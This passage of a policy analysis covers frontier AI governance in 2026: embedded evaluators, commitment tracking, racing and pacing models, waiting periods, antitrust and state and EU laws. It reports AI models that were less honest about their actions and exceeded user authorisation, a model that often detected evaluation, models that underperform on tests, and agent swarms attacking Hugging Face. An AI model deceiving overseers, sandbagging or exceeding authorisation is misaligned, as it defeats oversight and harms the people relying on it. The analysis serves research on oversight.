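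OpenAI's September guidelines did not cover internal use or public release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

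A safety case makes it easier to see where an argument could fail, because critics can attack a particular claim. But the people writing it may start with the conclusion and look for evidence to support it. The case therefore needs a reader who can see the evidence and has no stake in the release.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices. Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators in September 2026, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

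| Arrangement | People and time | Access | What they may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | A broad summary, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, announced in October | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot block |
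| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, agreed in November | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, agreed in November | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside the company |

The summer pilot was the most restrictive. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had removed from the public summary.

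METR has better terms at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. This right is valuable because redactions had already removed much of the best evidence from METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was developing AI.

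Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners. He thinks six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. A small team can still find serious problems, but if it finds none, that would be weak evidence that a company of Anthropic's size has none.

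Before METR, Anthropic had named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators called in an open letter for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds, which avoids this conflict but limits the work to what donors will support.

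OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the agreements partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. METR is examining misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find problems during training, and its work is mainly for them.

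The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat. They know first-hand how the company treats outside assessors, but are also in a dispute with it.

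### Checking whether companies keep their promises

According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments at OpenAI is meant to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic's policy does require the company to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether those procedures made anyone safer.

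Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to its policy, including a review of the first year. In 2024 the company found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, replaced some specified tasks without updating the policy, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, and failed to build a required safety margin into one set of tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show how easily a company that writes its own rules can resolve a breach by loosening them.

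External scorecards mostly measure what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public behaviour against eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have scored zero because it published nothing about its security, rather than because it had none.

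The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked independent experts to grade seven developers on 33 indicators for its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. These grades cover safety practices in general, so a company that had promised little could keep every promise and still get a low grade.

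By 2026, outsiders were also examining the reasoning behind a developer's claims. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. Such reviews can reveal weak arguments that a scorecard would miss, but Anthropic's policy does not require it to wait for a review before releasing a model.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer that keeps a promise to slow down may still not make the world much safer. Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing developers uses less compute for capability research and the other two respond. When all three race, each uses 50 percent of its compute for this research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The last column is a new calculation from his formulas.

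| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's share | Catastrophe if one holds back | Catastrophe if all three do | Restrained developer's chance of the prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |

The rivals slow down, but only partly. In the first row, a single developer achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would, while its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

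Whether rivals slow down at all depends on the size of the prize. If a rival has probability p of winning, finishing a month earlier improves its odds enough to raise its expected payoff by a fraction

κp(1 − p)Π / (B + pΠ),

where Π is the prize, B a developer's value without it and κ the contest sensitivity, as before. When one developer drops back, p rises for each of the other two from a third towards a half. Each month then matters more to the contest between them, because p(1 − p) rises from 0.22 to 0.25. But each rival also has more to lose in a catastrophe. With a prize of 3B, its expected stake rises from 2B to 2.5B.

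In this case, the larger stake has the greater effect. The bar that a month of delay must clear falls from 8.25 percent to about 7.5 percent, so the rivals slow down. If the prize were only half of B, the bar would rise slightly, from 2.9 to 3.0 percent, and they would speed up.

Gan shows that when one of N evenly matched developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize Π is worth more than N(N − 2)B, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3B, which is exactly its value in his baseline. With five, the threshold is 15B. One developer's restraint is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when there are many of them, unless they are already going as fast as they can.

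In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole race, so it can't reward a rival's restraint later. The model also leaves out regulators and public opinion, which a company might influence by holding back. In the model, restraint achieves little through competition alone, so a case for acting unilaterally has to depend on something else.

A company gives up little in the race by holding back a defective product, so holding back a good one would be better evidence of restraint. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

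### The race to the top

Anthropic's main answer is that good practices spread. Amodei calls this the "race to the top". A company that shows a responsible practice is feasible can create market pressure on others to adopt it.

His evidence comes mostly from recruitment. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

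This is plausible, since companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it is one chief executive's account of his own strategy, with no comparison group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practices it is proud of, so rivals could overestimate how much those practices attract candidates.

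The timing of other companies' policies fits Amodei's account but does not prove it. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three developers and found that all three had set conditions for halting development and were interested in outside oversight. Public concern or government pressure could also have produced these similarities.

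Regulators can help practices spread too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Once the law requires a practice, a company that ignores it risks legal penalties as well as losing recruits.

Embedded evaluators are the clearest recent test of the argument. Altman matched Amodei's pledge almost at once, and OpenAI had signed agreements within about two months, which counts in its favour. But OpenAI's terms were weaker, which suggests that it is easier for a rival to adopt a practice in name than to match its substance.

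The main objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the frontier to have this influence, and its presence there makes other developers go faster. Mowshowitz argues that the strategy therefore starts two races, one towards better practices and one towards more powerful AI. He considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the benefits of the first race don't justify the second. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

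Whether the strategy reduces risk depends on how much it improves safety elsewhere and how much it speeds up development. Nobody has measured either. The mechanism should work best for practices that are a small burden compared with the recruits and customers they attract, and worst for slowing down, which makes a company lose its lead. Anthropic's own policy has a similar limit. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard, but only if it can do so at a comparable or lower cost, and it doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

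Companies can also imitate each other in dropping commitments. A company that wants to abandon a burdensome promise can now cite Anthropic's decision to stop promising to pause.

### Boards, trusts and shareholders

A promise is more credible if someone other than the chief executive can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. This gives directors a defence if shareholders sue them over a costly delay, but it does not oblige them to be cautious, because courts leave them wide discretion in balancing these interests.

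Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, the trust would eventually elect a majority of the board, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing reviewers.

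When Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its safety policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. This is the trust's strongest power under the policy, and it is a useful check because a developer in a race can almost always make that argument. But the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust, so it could remove the check even if the trust objected.

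OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, although it owns only a minority of the shares. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, which gives the foundation more direct power over releases than Anthropic's trust has. But halting a release would reduce the value of the foundation's own shares.

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 changed these incentives. The company now has many shareholders who bought its shares for the return, and employees can see daily how a delay affects their wealth. Investors who can show that a company misled them about its safety practices can sue, which makes a false promise more expensive. The risk of a lawsuit also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

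A listing also makes the public purpose easier to enforce. Shareholders normally need to hold 2 percent of a Delaware public benefit corporation's shares to sue it for failing to balance its duties, which would be about $20 billion for a company worth $1 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A small group of investors who care about safety could now bring such a case, although they would still have to overcome the directors' wide discretion.

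The listing also complicates outside review. Anthropic's policy bars a reviewing organisation and the people who carry out the review from having a financial interest in the company. Before November, few outsiders could own its shares. As index funds add them, an evaluator could acquire an interest through an ordinary pension, so Anthropic will need to decide which holdings are too small to matter.

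## Agreements between developers to slow down

A developer that slows down alone loses its lead while most of the danger remains. In 2026, people inside the leading companies began asking for limits that would apply to all of those companies. They call this pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

### The proposals of 2026

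The signatories of the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that this allowed people to sign even if they doubted that the time to act had come. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

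In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. His next step after embedded evaluators was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight says such limits could apply to the compute used for training, the kind of training run, or the use of AI to improve AI.

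Altman replied that he agreed on the need for pacing, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also voiced support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed the White House accord later that month, but it does not cover speed.

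None of these answers included a limit or a date. Amodei's second essay, dated 30 November, is more specific. Two of its five principles for legislation concern speed. According to Common Dreams, one would require companies to meet safety thresholds before they advance their models. The other would impose a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors.

### How the waiting period works

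Lifland quotes the proposal in full. In practice it would work roughly like this:

1. A developer trains a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For the next 60 to 90 days, nobody may use that model to make future frontier models more capable.
3. The developer's researchers carry on with older models in the meantime. They can test the new model, and the developer can sell it.
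4. When the period ends, the new model can join the research, unless a qualified government agency has extended the wait.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models, with an exemption for safety work. The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen it over time.

The wait slows a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up research even more. In the invented example below, building each new model would take people 12 months without AI, and each generation of models doubles the speed of research.

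| Newest model | Speed of research with its help | Time to the next model, no wait | Time to the next model, two-month wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2 times | 6 months | 7 months |
| Second | 4 times | 3 months | 4 months |
| Third | 8 times | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |

In the first row, people do two months' worth of work during the wait. The remaining ten months' worth takes five months with the model's help. Each wait delays the next model by one month, only half the length of the wait, because the older methods still work at half the speed. More generally, a wait of W months causes a delay of

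W × (1 − old speed / new speed),

as long as the next model takes longer than W to build. The effect grows as the loop speeds up. The wait lengthens the first step by 17 percent and the third by 67 percent.

Two groups have estimated the effect of a waiting period using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland's estimates assume that a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

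| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

These estimates are highly uncertain, and they are not independent because they use the same model. The delays are short because researchers continue working with an AI model that is only slightly behind. For the same reason, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is a little too low.

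In Gan's calibration, racing developers who halve their research share finish the takeoff in about 22 months instead of 18. A new calculation from his formulas gives a 66 percent probability of catastrophe in that case, down from 75 percent. This is only a rough guide to what a four-month waiting period could achieve, because a waiting period would distribute the delay differently.

### Ways around the wait

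The rule applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. If the threshold were a 30 percent gain, three successive gains of 10 percent would exceed it without any of them triggering a wait. A better rule would compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait.

Developers could also manipulate the start date. They save copies of a model during training and could use an unfinished copy. The start date should therefore be when any copy first crosses the threshold, and research use should be prohibited from then on.

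An exemption for safety work is hard to do without, but it creates another loophole. Using a model to find errors in training code makes the next model both safer and more capable, and the developer can choose to record this as safety work. Researchers could also train an older model on the new model's answers, then use the older model freely. If a law covered only a developer's own models, the developer's staff could use a rival's new model instead.

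A developer could also comply fully and still make up for lost time by putting more compute into research. Lifland prefers to cap that compute directly. A cap would be close to the common rule in Gan's model, but better algorithms would let developers achieve more under the same cap.

### When rivals slow down without a regulator

Fudenberg and Koh's model, from September 2026, shows when two profit-seeking firms would voluntarily slow down. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

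There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β and both are positive. Development has no direct cost, so only the danger gives a firm a reason to slow down.

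Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, while the leader stops at its preferred distance above the threshold and waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, two firms that are level at the threshold are each worth

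1 / (r − g(α − β)) if they pace, and 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) if they race,

as multiples of their current yearly profit. Pacing is worth more when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). This is the lower boundary. Below it, a firm gains by breaking away even though its rival immediately does the same.

The same payoffs give a second boundary, at λ = (1 − g)α. A firm far ahead of its rival controls the danger alone, and above this boundary it prefers to stay at the threshold even if the rival keeps racing. Racing in every situation is then no longer an equilibrium.

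With invented values of α = 0.6, β = 0.4, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3 a year, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.30.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of each firm if both race | Value of each firm if both pace | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 5 | Either |
| 0.40 | 2.0 | 5 | Pacing only |

In the second row, both firms would be worth 50 percent more if they both paced, but they can still get stuck in a race. If only one stops, the other keeps advancing the frontier, so the danger remains and the firm that stopped loses profit.

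When the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome, even if they can threaten to punish each other for breaking an agreement. When the hazard is high, perpetual racing can't last, because either firm can stop and leave the other in front. The firm in front then controls the danger and has its own reason to slow down.

Pacing becomes easier when disaster is more likely, safety research is faster, or firms are more patient. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall to 0.04 and 0.12, because firms give up less growth by waiting for safety to catch up. Patience matters when the hazard rises with distance, since more of the danger lies in the future. But when the hazard rises steadily from zero, firms may still race even if safety advances almost as fast as they do, because they move into danger only slowly.

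### Hidden progress and disagreement about the danger

In the analysis so far, each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed delay before a new capability becomes visible and begins to produce profit and risk, to represent AI models that developers use only internally.

Suppose the lag in the example is six months. A firm that secretly switches from a speed of 0.5 to full speed gains a lead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 before its rival notices. When the firm releases its more advanced system, that lead raises its profit by 16 percent, and the firm keeps the lead even if the rival then races too. If the lag is one month, the lead raises profit by only 2.5 percent, so cheating is less tempting.

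In the example's low-hazard region, where the hazard above the threshold is less than 0.10 a year, firms race by choice. A hazard just below 0.10 still gives almost a one-in-ten chance of disaster in a single year. The public would probably reject that risk, but the firms in the model consider only their own lost profits.

Both firms in the model know the hazard, but real developers disagree about it. To extend the model's reasoning, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.20. The first wants to race whatever the other does, and the second can't make itself safe by stopping, so the least worried developer sets the pace. Better evidence could change that developer's mind, and a public statement could help firms that are already worried expect restraint from one another. But if a company still sincerely believes its models are safe, only a rule it can't refuse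 will make it slow down.

The fixed speed of safety research is also a strong assumption, because developers can move staff to safety work during a slowdown. If alignment takes many years, as Lifland expects, g is low and voluntary restraint becomes harder. With g at 0.1, the boundaries in the example rise to 0.18 and 0.54, so the firms would need to fear disaster more before they slowed down, even though the public would have more reason to want a slowdown.

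### What outsiders would have to check

Each developer needs to know that the others are keeping to an agreement. Someone would have to check at least the following:

| What to check | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute used for research | Records of computing jobs, cloud bills, electricity use | The same chips also serve customers |
| Capability of internal models | Tests of unreleased models and saved copies | Models can underperform, and tests can be too easy |
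| Use of AI in research | Records of which model did which work | Staff can label capability work as safety work |

Tests of internal models are particularly unreliable. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that testers were evaluating it. Assessors should also check the other two kinds of evidence, since a sudden increase in research compute or in a model's internal use could reveal progress that the tests missed.

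Rival developers are poorly suited to checking each other's compliance because they would learn each other's secrets. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. An evaluator inside each company could see its records and tell the other companies only whether that company had kept to the limit. If evaluators reported monthly, they could shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model without publishing any research.

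METR's access at Anthropic might allow this kind of check. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators would need to be broader, because those evaluators are not there to check the company's own commitments. A government agency would also need the power to demand records from companies that refuse to take part.

### The antitrust problem

Developers could break the law just by signing an agreement to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can be crimes, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

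Holland & Knight explain that courts use two tests for agreements between competitors. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning that a court does not consider their benefits. For restrictions that are part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to develop AI more slowly could look like a restriction on output. Joint safety research would be much easier to defend if each company still set its own timetable.

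A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they claimed that competition was making their products dangerous.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection from antitrust liability. Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures, and members that notify the government are liable only for actual losses rather than three times that amount. A shared alignment laboratory could qualify. But the act generally does not protect agreements that restrict the members' other research, as an agreement to slow development would.

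By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

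Others think an exemption is unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both could be right about joint testing, but that wouldn't settle whether companies may agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

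Developers have several legal options for joint safety work without an antitrust exemption, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room than the debate suggests. They could submit a plan to the Justice Department, which would say whether it intended to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who leads the antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. A favourable answer would lower the risk of prosecution, but customers could still sue.

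In October, the department was also reportedly considering new guidance. One model is a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. On 17 November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether companies needed clearer guidance.

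A company can also adopt a limit alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, and rivals can copy it if each decides independently. The risk grows if public announcements start to look like negotiation.

A law that imposed the waiting period would avoid most of these problems. Companies would have no agreement to defend, and they could lobby for the law together. The law would also bind developers that didn't want to take part, whereas an antitrust exemption would only allow willing companies to sign an agreement.

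### The White House accord

The agreement that developers did sign, the White House accord of 29 September, has four layers, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities during training and use.
2. An internal team verifies the safety controls.
3. An independent outside auditor reviews them.
4. A committee of the board oversees the whole process.

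The document is 308 words long and sets out what companies "should" do, with no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. AI Central argues that the signatories already had versions of all four layers, so they gave up little. The accord could still matter if auditors found problems that the companies had missed, or if Congress turned it into law, a possibility the text mentions.

Gan argues that the accord does not remove the incentive for speed. Audits may lead developers to do more safety work, but each developer can still choose how much compute to use for capability research and still gains from finishing first.

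In his calibration, safety knowledge would grow about 1.6 times as fast if every developer raised the share of compute it used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent. A new calculation from his formulas shows that this would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 46 percent without a speed limit, if developers kept using half their compute for capability research.

But they would speed up in response. In the model, they put all their remaining compute into capability research and finish in about 16 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe then falls only to 53.6 percent, so the speedup cancels about a quarter of the benefit. If the developers are under a common rule, Gan's figure is 4.1 percent.

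The response in the model is probably too strong, because developers that used all their remaining compute for research would have none left to serve customers. Even so, the accord's auditors should track how quickly each company develops new capabilities as well as how much safety work it does. Otherwise a company could pass every audit while using its safety improvements to justify going faster.

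### Cartels, outsiders and weak limits

Ferguson's suspicion about moats has some basis. If developers agreed to slow down, each could save billions on training without losing customers to the others, much as members of a cartel profit by producing less. Rules can also favour established companies that can afford large legal and safety teams. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei's plan gives regulators great power without explaining how to keep them trustworthy.

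A waiting period would be a poor tool for a cartel, because companies could still compete on price and sell their new models immediately, and a slower frontier would give smaller rivals more time to catch up. Suspicion of collusion would be harder to answer if the companies also negotiated prices or release dates. A public agency should therefore set the limit and apply it only to frontier models. It could also help pay for evaluating new entrants, so that the cost didn't keep them out.

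The next objection is that slowing down helps whoever refuses to join. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the 60-to-90-day wait delayed American developers by 3.5 to 5 months and did not slow Chinese ones, it would use up 29 to 83 percent of that lead. Amodei replies that slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to protect the lead. His reply is plausible if the lead is close to 12 months, but a six-month lead would leave little room to extend the wait without an agreement with China.

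Many safety advocates think the waiting period is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day version hardly worth discussing. He assumes six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, the six waits would add only 12 weeks in total. Gould and Bostock note that the 60-day version would also fall far short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

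Amodei calls the 14-day wait a first small step. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown but still thinks the wait is useful practice. Anthropic can learn which research its staff would normally have given to a new model, and whether the exemption for safety work works in practice. If it shares those findings with METR, a regulator would have some evidence for setting the length of a compulsory wait.

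## Laws: audits, power to block, and liability

A regulator can enforce a waiting period only if a legislature has given it the power to do so. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, but the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had. Most of these laws require developers to disclose risks. A law can also let officials block a model, or make developers pay for harm so that they take more of the danger into account.

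### The laws in December 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Large developers have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

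The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models and critical incidents | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
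| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Can officials withdraw a model? | Yes | No | No |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. In the autumn, Newsom signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

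A law that applies only after release doesn't cover models that developers use only internally, such as one of the two that attacked Hugging Face. The EU's duties mostly apply once a model is on the market, so a model used only for internal research may not be covered. California's law does cover internal use. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than half in the three months between summaries.

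The fines differ far more than the duties. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in enough to cover California's maximum fine in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or eleven days' revenue. Even the EU fine might not deter a company that expected a month's head start to be worth more.

No authority appears to have fined a developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. New York's law was not yet in force, and the EU had been able to impose fines for only four months. California sued OpenAI in November, but news accounts describe claims under much older laws.

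### Disclosure and audits

SB 53 turns a voluntary safety framework into a legal duty by allowing fines for developers that break their own published rules. But developers still write those rules, so they can reduce their legal risk by promising less. The EU partly avoids this problem by setting the basic duties itself.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California requires public disclosures, while the EU requires developers to inform regulators. Publication lets researchers and rivals' staff look for mistakes, but it gives the developer a reason to leave out anything commercially sensitive. A regulator can see the sensitive information but may lack staff who understand it.

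An audit is meant to check whether disclosures are true. In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those risks. The testing would be done by either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. He compared this with how the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft.

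Anthropic put a version of the idea in a draft bill that it showed to members of Congress in the autumn. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each developer periodically. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

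Evaluators who are paid the same whatever they find still have a reason to please a client who can hire someone else next year. Developers could also consult evaluators privately until one clears the model. If each of five evaluators has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a developer that can try all five has a 67 percent chance of getting it cleared.

An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues had auditors randomly assigned to some factories, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work, while other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The independent auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. An AI model's ability to deceive is harder to measure than smoke, but auditors chosen and paid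 by AI companies have much the same incentive to report what their clients want. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, has said the company is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping".

### Who could stop a model

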